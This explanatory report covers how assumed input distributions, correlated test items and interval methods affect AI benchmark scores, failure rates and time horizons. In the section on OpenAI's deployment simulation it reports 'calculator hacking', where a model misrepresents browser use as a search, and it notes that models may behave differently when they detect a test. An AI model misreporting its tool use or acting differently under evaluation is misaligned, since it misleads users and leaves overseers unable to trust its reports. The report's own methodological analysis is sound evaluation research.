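# How assumed input and task-time distributions affect AI evaluation results

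## What an evaluation statistic estimates and where distributions enter

In an AI evaluation, researchers give an AI model a set of questions or tasks, grade the results and reduce the grades to a few numbers. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many developers have committed to using such numbers to decide which safeguards an AI model needs. In this report, "AI model" means the system under test, and "statistical model" means the set of equations that an analyst fits to the evaluation results.

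Suppose an AI model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly and scores 75%. That figure can describe three different things.

A model's score on a 200-question test can describe its accuracy on those 200 questions. Because AI models usually answer with some randomness, even this reading assumes that the run was typical of repeated runs. The score can also describe accuracy on all the questions the test's writers might have produced by the same method, but only if the 200 behave like a random draw from that larger pool. Or it can describe accuracy on the questions people ask the model in actual use, provided that the test has the same mix of questions or the analyst knows the difference and corrects for it.

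The quantity that evaluators want to estimate is called the target quantity, or estimand. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that a benchmark score is an inference, not a plain measurement, because anyone who treats it as evidence of capability has already assumed something about what the capability is and how it appears in a test.

### Three statistics

A benchmark score, such as the 75% above, is the share of items in a fixed set that an AI model gets right, or its average grade on them.

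A failure rate is the share of inputs on which an AI model does something it should not, such as helping with a dangerous request or deleting a user's files. It is calculated the same way as a benchmark score. But the failure rates that matter for safety are often close to zero, and safety decisions depend on how close they are.

A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as a task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the time a skilled person needs for the task (the human time) grows. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the success curve p(t) as the average probability of success on tasks with human time t. The quantity to be estimated, the time horizon at probability q, is the t at which p(t) = q. If an AI model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of two-hour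 tasks, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes and its 50% horizon is two hours. Both figures are human times, not the time the AI model spends working.

### Test inputs and inputs in use

The test distribution is the mix of inputs that the test items come from, or that the analyst treats them as coming from. The deployment distribution is the mix that the AI model receives in use. Suppose a 200-question test is half arithmetic and half law, and the AI model gets 90 of the 100 arithmetic questions and 60 of the 100 law questions right. If four fifths of users' questions concern law, the expected accuracy in use is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

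Differences of this size between kinds of work are common. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves AI models to users. Any single success rate for "research tasks" depends on how often each kind of task comes up.

The target quantity may also differ in kind between the two settings. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), the target is one AI model's accuracy for a curated benchmark, and users' mean satisfaction for a set of conversations that stands in for a deployed system's traffic.

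### Independence, the binomial model and confidence intervals

Two results are independent if learning one does not change the odds of the other, as with separate coin tosses. An AI model's results on five questions about the same passage are usually not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong.

The binomial model describes the number of successes in n independent trials that share one success probability p. The expected number of successes is np, and the variance is np(1 − p). With n = 200 and p = 0.75, the expected number is 150 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 6, so counts between 138 and 162 would be unsurprising.

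A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that should contain the target quantity in 95% of repeated evaluations. For a score of 0.75 on 200 questions, the usual formula is 0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), which gives 69% to 81%. Coverage is how often the method's intervals actually contain the target. A nominal 95% interval with 80% coverage misses four times as often as it should. Analysts can check coverage by simulation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, does this by holding a benchmark fixed, simulating 1,000 fresh evaluations with four answers per question, and counting how often each kind of interval contains the true mean.

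### The same questions or new ones

"Repeated evaluations" can mean asking the same questions again or drawing new ones, and the two give different intervals. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the quantity estimated in the first case benchmark accuracy and the quantity estimated in the second generalized accuracy.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, illustrates the difference with the extreme case of an AI model that always solves half of the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. The model scores exactly 50% on every rerun, so its score on the fixed benchmark has no sampling noise. The binomial formula still assigns that score the largest variance the formula allows. If new problems were drawn, the score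 would vary, because the new set could contain more problems that the model can solve.

Real benchmarks can come fairly close to this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. For the typical AI model in the study, pooling its 495 runs into a single binomial count gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99.

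The reason lies in how the variance of a score divides. With N problems and R runs of each,

variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N

where B is the variance of the success probability from one problem to another and W is the average run-to-run variance on a single problem. More runs shrink only W/R. More problems shrink both parts. If the target is accuracy on the fixed set, B drops out, since nobody is drawing new problems. Zhou and colleagues estimate that unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for new problems by at most 14% for the median AI model. That figure comes from one benchmark at one setting of the AI models' randomness, and a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would leave more for reruns to remove.

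The right target depends on the use. Ye argues that a comparison of two AI models on a published benchmark concerns the fixed set of problems, while a question about general ability treats the problems as representing a larger population. A decision to release an AI model nearly always concerns inputs that nobody has tested yet.

### Quantiles, tails and the lognormal distribution

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies. The median is the 50% quantile. If five tasks take people 5, 10, 20, 40 and 600 minutes, the median is 20 minutes and the mean is 135, because the length of the longest task raises the mean but doesn't affect the median. The tail of a distribution contains its rare, extreme values, here the 600-minute task.

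Task times are often skewed, with many short values and a few very long ones. They are commonly described by a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation from the median multiplies or divides the time by a fixed factor. If the median is 30 minutes and the factor is 3, about 68% of tasks take between 10 and 90 minutes, and about 1 in 1,250 takes longer than 16 hours. If the factor is 4, the middle 68% take between 7.5 and 120 minutes. A modest sample could easily be too small to distinguish these two ranges, yet the share of tasks longer than 16 hours is nearly eight times as large with the higher factor, at about 1 in 160.

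### Where an analyst assumes a distribution

Distributions enter an evaluation at four points: which inputs are sampled, how results vary and depend on one another, what shape the tail has beyond the observed data, and how success changes with the time a task takes humans.

Sampling inputs for a benchmark means sampling wordings as well as subjects. A benchmark's author chooses one phrasing of each question, and phrasings by the same author tend to resemble each other. Jo and Wilson compared the scores of seven open AI models on original benchmark questions with their scores on many rewordings, across eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different result, by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, although Jo and Wilson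 also found bias in the larger GPT-4.1.

Evaluators also deliberately change which tasks they sample. The November 2026 update in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon is defined relative to a task distribution, so a horizon on the new suite is, strictly, a different target quantity from a horizon on the old one.

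Assumptions about variation and dependence mostly affect the interval. For DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) was 0.44 points when all questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when the calculation allowed for shared passages. Results can also show overdispersion, which is more variation than independent trials with one common success probability would produce. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run instead had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of a task, the number METR now launches, would all succeed on only 1 task in 64. Nguyen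 and Fithian call the standard time-horizon calculation's assumption of independent results "certainly wrong", but add that the resulting success curve may still be right.

Estimates of the tail beyond the observed data depend almost entirely on the assumed distribution. An AI model that fails on 1 input in 10,000 has a 98% chance of passing a test of 200 inputs without a failure, so a clean result cannot distinguish it from one that fails a hundred times less often. Measuring very high reliability on tasks raises the same difficulty. METR does not report a 99% time horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

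Estimating a time horizon also requires an assumption about the shape of the success curve between and beyond the tasks tested. METR's published method uses an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of human time. The chosen shape determines the estimate where tasks are sparse, because a poor choice can be corrected only with data from many tasks.

### Sampling error and assumption error

Sampling error is the gap between an estimate and the value the same procedure would give with unlimited data. Assumption error is the gap between that value and the target quantity.

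In the example with arithmetic and law, the test score converges to 75% as questions are added, while accuracy in use is 66%. With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.1 points and the assumption error is 9 points, so the typical total error (the root of the mean squared error) is 9.5 points. With 20,000 questions of the same mix, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value, to between 74.4% and 75.6%, but the typical total error is still 9.0 points. A random sample of only 100 questions from actual use would have a typical error of 4.7 points.

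More data of the same kind exposes some wrong assumptions. For example, repeated runs reveal overdispersion, and more medium-length tasks can reveal a bend in the success curve. But adding test questions, however many, does not show what users will ask.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) separates random from systematic error in METR's human task times. METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known, although that time often comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. Allowing for random error in those times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizons moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. Some of that stability is to be expected, because an error that multiplies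 every horizon by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. The source is a forum post, and an AI wrote almost all of its code, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

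## How the mix of test inputs changes a score or failure rate

The calculation for the test of arithmetic and law questions has a general form, which applies to failure rates as well as scores. If type k makes up a share w_k of the inputs, and the AI model fails on a fraction f_k of that type, then

average failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K

where the shares add up to 1.

Suppose an AI model fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 20% of hostile ones, which come from people trying to make it misbehave. If 10% of test inputs are hostile, the measured failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%. If only 0.1% of inputs in real use are hostile, the failure rate in real use is 0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 20%, or about 0.12%, which is about 17 times lower than the test result.

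The mix also affects how large an improvement appears. Hostile inputs cause 96% of failures in this test but only 17% of failures in use. Halving the failure rate on hostile inputs would cut the overall failure rate to 1.09% in the test, but only to 0.11% in use. The mix can also change how models rank. A second AI model that fails on 0.05% of ordinary inputs and 30% of hostile ones would fail more often than the first in the test (about 3.0%) but less often in use (0.08%). The two models have equal failure rates when about 0.5% of inputs are hostile.

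A test can also understate the failure rate. With no hostile inputs, it would give this AI model a failure rate of 0.1%. If 2% of inputs in use were hostile, the actual rate would be 0.5%, five times higher. Even if only 0.1% were hostile, which would barely change the average, the test would have missed a whole kind of failure. A service that handles 10 million messages a day would receive 10,000 hostile ones and fail on 2,000 of them. Each of these failures counts the same in the average as a harmless error, although it may do far more damage.

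### Reweighting the results

An analyst who knows how common each input type is in use can correct for the difference by weighting each test result by its type's share in use divided by that type's share in the test. In the example, hostile inputs get a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 and ordinary ones get 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11. The weighted average estimates the failure rate in use, provided the inputs within each type resemble those in use. If the test's hostile inputs are cruder than the ones real attackers write, the corrected figure is still wrong.

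Reweighting has a cost in precision. If n results are independent and each has variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × Σr² / (Σr)². An unweighted average of m results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σr)² / Σr²

which equals n when all weights are the same and shrinks when a few are large. Take a test with 990 chat questions and 10 coding tasks, for a product where half of the use is coding. Each chat question gets a weight of about 0.5 and each coding task a weight of 50. The effective sample size is about 40, because ten tasks determine half of the result.

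The formula treats every result as equally noisy, which is misleading when failures are concentrated in one type of input. Suppose the AI model never fails on ordinary inputs and fails on 20% of hostile ones, which again make up 0.1% of use. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about ten hostile inputs and two failures, and the standard error would be 71% of the estimated rate. A half-hostile sample of the same size has an effective size of only about 5,000, but it would contain about 1,000 failures, which would reduce the standard error to 3% of the rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, suggests estimating rare failures this way, by deliberately skewing the sample and correcting for it later. The correction depends on knowing how common hostile inputs are. If their true share is twice what the analyst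 assumes, the estimate will be half the true rate, regardless of sample size.

### A worst-case bound

Often nobody knows the shares in use, but an analyst can defend a limit on how different they are. Let P_test(x) and P_use(x) be the probabilities of input x in the test and in use, and let f(x) be the AI model's failure rate on it. Suppose no input is more than G times as common in use as in the test, so that P_use(x) ≤ G × P_test(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by f(x) and adding over all inputs gives

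failure rate in use ≤ G × failure rate in the test.

With a test failure rate of 0.1% and G = 5, the failure rate in use is at most 0.5%. It reaches 0.5% only if every failure occurs on inputs that are five times as common in use as in the test, so the bound is often loose. In the example with 10% hostile test inputs, G is 1.11 and the bound is 2.3%, nearly 20 times the actual rate.

The limit must hold for each individual input, not just for each broad type of input. The formula uses the true test rate, so with a finite test the analyst should put in an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate.

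The bound doesn't cover inputs that the test could never produce, because P_test(x) is zero for them and no value of G is large enough. If these inputs make up a share ε of use, the AI model might fail on all of them, so the argument can show only that the failure rate in use is at most G × the test failure rate + ε. If 1% of use consists of such inputs, this limit is at least 1% even when the model never fails on the test.

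### Changing the weights on existing benchmarks

Most benchmark scores give every question equal weight. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, a 2024 Microsoft study, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (also cited as Siska et al.) tested how much that choice matters. They scored 8 to 14 AI models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation on each of four benchmarks, using 1,000 to 1,200 prompts per benchmark. The benchmarks cover logical inference (ANLI), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA) and news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail).

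They first checked whether prompts were related, meaning that the same AI models tended to succeed or fail on them. For comparison, they shuffled each model's results among the prompts, which keeps its total score but breaks any link between prompts. On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the full distribution of similarities between prompts differed clearly from the shuffled one. Some tests on single summary figures found no difference, but one of them could not have found any, because it used the average share of models with matching results on two prompts. That average depends only on the models' total scores, which shuffling doesn't change.

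Ailem and colleagues then grouped the prompts by these patterns and recomputed the scores, either keeping one representative prompt per group or weighting prompts by their distance from that representative. Some AI models moved by as many as five places in the rankings. The weights came from the models' results rather than from records of what people ask, so the changes show that rankings can be fragile, but not which ranking is right for a given use.

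A further experiment used 100,000 random sets of weights. Accuracy shifted by up to 10% on three benchmarks and 3% on the summaries. The top two AI models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the draws, which means they were nearly tied. Random weights of this kind give a score a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)), where p is the accuracy and n the number of prompts. This is almost the same as the ordinary sampling error, about 1.4 points for 1,200 prompts and 50% accuracy. The extremes of 100,000 draws lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, so shifts of several points are expected by chance. Real changes in use shift the weights of whole groups of related questions together, and can move a score further than random weights do.

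The study found that shared reasons for failure, such as an inability to add up the games in a tennis match, predicted similar results on ANLI prompts, but similar wording did not. Sorting a test by subject can therefore miss the differences that matter for weighting.

### Phrasing as part of the mix

To separate an AI model's accuracy from the effect of a benchmark's wording, Jo and Wilson write the result on question i as

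result = θ_i + s(x_i) + random error

where θ_i is the AI model's accuracy averaged over all natural wordings of the question and s(x_i) is the effect of the wording x_i that the benchmark happens to use. If the wordings share an author's habits, the effects need not cancel out over many questions. The results alone cannot reveal the problem. Raising every θ_i by some amount and lowering every s(x_i) by the same amount predicts exactly the same data.

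To account for the effect of wording, Jo and Wilson reword each question many times and average the results for that question. To get a confidence interval, they draw questions at random with replacement, average the questions' means, and repeat this many times. They resample whole questions because rewordings of one question are not independent evidence. For GPT-4.1 mini, they found a gap of up to 8 percentage points between the original and reworded versions of a film-recommendation test. Accuracy on different wordings of a single question varied much more, typically by 10 to 50 points for small open AI models and by up to 30 for the GPT-4.1 models. The rewordings need to resemble what users write. Jo and Wilson had GPT-4.1 mini reword the science questions in one of their tests, and its phrasing may be tidier than that of hurried users.

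Studies disagree on whether rewording test questions mainly lowers scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) systematically paraphrases benchmark questions and concludes that benchmarks may compare AI models reasonably well but overstate their absolute performance. Jo and Wilson found that scores shifted in both directions with no clear pattern, and that some rankings changed. More capable models are still sensitive to wording. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents built on these models often handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but could fail when the same instruction was reworded.

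### Tests drawn from real use

Taking test inputs from real conversations does not by itself make them representative. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real ChatGPT prompts on which earlier AI models misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report failure rates both on these prompts and in ordinary ChatGPT traffic after release:

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Test rate ÷ rate in use |
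|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single correction factor would turn the test results into rates in use. The extremism test gave 0% for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the rate in use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. The mix of prompts may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI tests the AI model without the additional safeguards that protect users, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which accompanied an August update of ChatGPT. The document also warns that error rates on challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. Such tests are still useful for comparing models on hard cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles challenging requests from production and from human attackers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this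 result does not show how often either model fails in ordinary use.

To forecast how often a new AI model would misbehave in use, Williams and colleagues instead took a uniform random sample of users' messages to an existing model. They kept each conversation up to the sampled message and had the new model write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including disallowed sexual content and false claims about using tools. Several of these categories came, with small changes, from the company's "production evaluations" of December 2025. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real traffic. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

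The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 would mean an actual rate of about 7 or 15. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts.

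For GPT-5.4, a simpler forecast, which assumed that the previous AI model's rates would continue, did about as well on average as the simulation method of Williams and colleagues. They had registered the prediction that their method would beat it. Their method had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was not lower. In nine categories the rate had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so there was little change for the simulation to detect. In the other 11, their method had the smaller error in eight. The test was not quite a forecast made before release, because the researchers revised their method after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at the outcomes.

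The largest error, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the AI model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations as well as on those of GPT-5.2. The change of conversations accounted for at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and ChatGPT, including how tools responded, rather than from the mismatch in users' inputs. However, the releases came within months of each other, and Williams and colleagues caution that the result does not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what an AI model can do.

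Realistic inputs also look less like tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% or more in each group of conventional tests. If an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test, artificial inputs distort the failure rates f_k themselves, which reweighting cannot correct.

Privacy rules restrict what such a sample can contain. The ChatGPT study covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and access through other companies' software. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining traffic, and the bound G cannot extend them to the excluded uses.

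Outside researchers have no access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the rate in actual use. The method did worst on failures involving tools and long tasks, where the raw errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat contains mostly short chats and few such tasks.

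What people ask also changes over time with new tools, news events and school terms. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation in misbehavior rates while an AI model was in service was larger than the typical change between releases. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of the variation. Recent conversations are probably a better guide than older ones, although a longer period covers more seasonal uses.

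Rare hostile users are harder to cover. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1 million, and OpenAI says its experiments are limited in practice to behaviors that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. The simulation also generates only one response per conversation, so it does not show how an attacker would adapt to the new AI model.

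OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests, though their results can differ from those seen with real users. In conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult, the share of responses that broke OpenAI's self-harm policy rose from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Online experiments with real users showed no increase. Both results could be correct, because if such conversations accounted for one message in 10,000, the change would add only about 0.7 failures per 100,000 messages, which an experiment could easily miss. The simulated users may also behave unlike real ones, and OpenAI said it would investigate the difference after launch.

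## When error bars on benchmark scores are wrong

A test can contain exactly the right mix of inputs and still come with misleading error bars. The usual error bar rests on a short derivation. Suppose a test has n items, and the result on each has variance σ². The variance of the total is the sum of these variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different items. If the items are independent, the covariances are zero and the total has variance nσ². The score is the total divided by n, so

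variance of the score = σ² / n.

For items marked right or wrong, the variance of an item's score is σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy. Substituting the observed score for p, dividing by the number of items n, and taking the square root gives the standard error in the usual formula. The formula multiplies this by 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center.

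Dropping the covariances requires the items to be independent. Using 1.96 requires the score to roughly follow a bell curve over repeated tests, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for large n. Using the observed score for p also requires enough items for the two to be close. The items can vary in difficulty. If they are drawn at random from a larger pool and the AI model answers each one once, a single result has variance p(1 − p) however much the difficulty varies.

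### Perfect scores and small tests

Suppose an AI model answers 50 of 50 questions correctly. The formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 50) = 0, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 50 correct answers don't prove that the model never makes mistakes. With 49 correct answers, the interval runs from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It contains every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from p itself:

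|score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a perfect score, this simplifies to p ≥ n / (n + 3.84), which is 92.9% for n = 50. For 49 correct answers out of 50, the interval is 89.5% to 99.6%. On a safety test, a perfect score means zero observed failures, and statisticians also have one-sided bounds for that case.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies to see how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They then compared several methods of computing intervals, including the bootstrap, which Jo and Wilson also used and which resamples the observed results with replacement.

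On 100-item tests, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They did worse on smaller tests, and so did the bootstrap, which also gives a zero-width interval after a perfect score. Wilson intervals came close to the stated coverage at every test size. So did a simple Bayesian method, which starts with a prior that treats all accuracies as equally likely, updates it with the results and reports the middle 95% of the updated distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which works directly from binomial probabilities, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

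The 92.5% coverage is an average over all accuracies, so coverage at a particular accuracy can be lower. With 100 independent questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the usual interval has 94.3% coverage under the binomial distribution. At a true accuracy of 98%, its coverage falls to 87%, because 13% of tests end in a perfect score and a zero-width interval. The Wilson interval has 94.9% coverage at that accuracy. The usual method is therefore weakest when measuring very reliable AI models or rare failures.

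The Bayesian intervals did well partly because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues tried accuracies concentrated in other ranges, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but the problem shrank quickly as items were added.

For independent questions, the study supports Wilson intervals more than Bayesian statistics, since the simpler Wilson method did about as well. Bowyer and colleagues also accept that the usual method is normally good enough when its assumptions hold, and that it works well with thousands of items. They don't give a minimum safe size, because it depends on the data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, but reports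 that one Bayesian method designed for comparing two AI models on small tests gets worse beyond about 125 items.

### Related items

A Wilson interval still assumes independent items. Suppose instead that the items come in task families of m items each, and that any two results in a family have correlation r. The total for one family then includes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ², so its variance is mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r). The last factor is the design effect:

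design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The design effect is the factor by which the variance of the score exceeds what it would be if the items were independent. With 20 families of 10 items and a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 items carry as much information as about 54 independent ones (200 / 3.7). For a score of 75%, the usual 95% interval, which assumes independent items, is 69% to 81%. The correct interval is about 63% to 87%. The usual interval would contain the true accuracy only about 69% of the time.

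Writing more items for the same families hardly increases the test's effective size. With 100 items in each of the 20 families, the test has 2,000 items but an effective size of only 65, and adding more items can't raise it above 20 / 0.3 = 67. Doubling the number of families to 40, with 10 items in each, raises the effective size to 108.

Analysts don't need to know r to correct the standard error. Miller recommended that AI evaluators use clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The analyst subtracts the overall score from each result, adds up these differences within each family, squares the family totals and sums them:

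clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ (family total)²).

If scores within a family of related questions tend to be high or low together, their differences from the mean add up instead of canceling, and the standard error grows. For MGSM, a set of 250 math questions, each in ten languages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 within a family. For RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the factor was only 1.10.

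The clustered formula needs many families, because it estimates the variation between families from the families in the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems in which each template produces many variants. A small math model with 1.5 billion parameters answered the problems. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems, with the same mix of difficulty each time, but from different numbers of templates:

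| Templates × problems from each | Actual standard deviation of the score | Coverage if problems are treated as independent | Coverage if whole templates are resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that assumed independence were about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the actual spread of scores more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap version of clustered standard errors, improved coverage a great deal, but coverage was still too low with ten templates. Coverage in the top row exceeds 95% because the templates were drawn without replacement from a limited pool, which makes scores vary less than the formula assumes.

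When a test has few families, the correlation has to be estimated from other data. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 from a separate pilot set of 15 original questions and their variants, then widened the usual intervals by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage on the concentrated tests to between 93% and 98%. When the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage with the same correction reached only 76% for ten templates.

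The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Across 129 publicly submitted systems, Qiu found a median correlation within repositories of 0.034. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within rules is about 0.9, so several thousand questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

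A large design effect makes a score more uncertain only if a repeated evaluation could contain other groups of problems. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has no templates, so Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty level. The usual intervals had 58% coverage when each simulated test took all its problems from 12 of the 35 groups, and 99% coverage when every test had the same mix of groups.

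Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests made up of families of related questions. Their settings imply strong correlations within families, with a median of about 0.6. In small tests, the usual intervals and Miller's clustered intervals both fell short of their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success probability for each family reached the stated coverage at every size tested. That model had the same structure as the program that generated the data, so this result shows how well it works when its assumptions are correct. But its coverage stayed close to the stated level even when the true accuracies came from other distributions.

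Putting the effective sample size into a Wilson interval is a shortcut. For 200 correct answers out of 200, the lower limit is 98.1% if the items are independent and 93.4% if the effective size is 54. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this kind of substitution as a rough first approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlated results instead. The correlation r can't be estimated from a perfect score, because the families show no differences, so both approaches then need a value of r from earlier tests or the analyst's judgment.

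### Comparing two AI models

Two AI models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. The variance of the difference between their scores is

variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × their covariance.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 questions. Both are right on 130 and both are wrong on 40, while A alone is right on 20 and B alone on 10. A therefore scores 75% and B 70%. Treating the scores as unrelated gives the 5-point difference a standard error of 4.5 points, but calculating it question by question gives 2.7. The 95% interval for the difference is then −0.3 to 10.3 points, instead of −4 to 14. Overlapping error bars on two separate scores are therefore a poor test of whether the models differ. *DiagnosticIQ* uses its wider margins to argue that three leading AI models cannot be separated. Supporting that conclusion would require intervals for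 the differences between the models, which could be narrower.

Pairing may not remove the correlation within families. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of similarly ranked AI models on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median correlation of the differences within a subject was only 0.001, but with so many questions per subject, even that small correlation gives a design effect of nearly 2. Two pairs had design effects of 31.5 and 6.7 because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects. These estimates are rough because there are only 14 subjects, and they matter only for claims about subjects beyond those 14, as the MATH-500 result shows.

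On small paired tests, the usual interval for the difference in accuracy between two models also contains the true difference less often than stated. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian method that used the pairing did better when the models' true accuracies differed, but had very similar coverage when they were exactly the same.

### More runs or more questions

Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. If B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs on the same question, the correlation between two runs on a question is r = B / (B + W). The design effect, calculated from r, then measures how much counting every run as a separate question understates the variance of the benchmark score.

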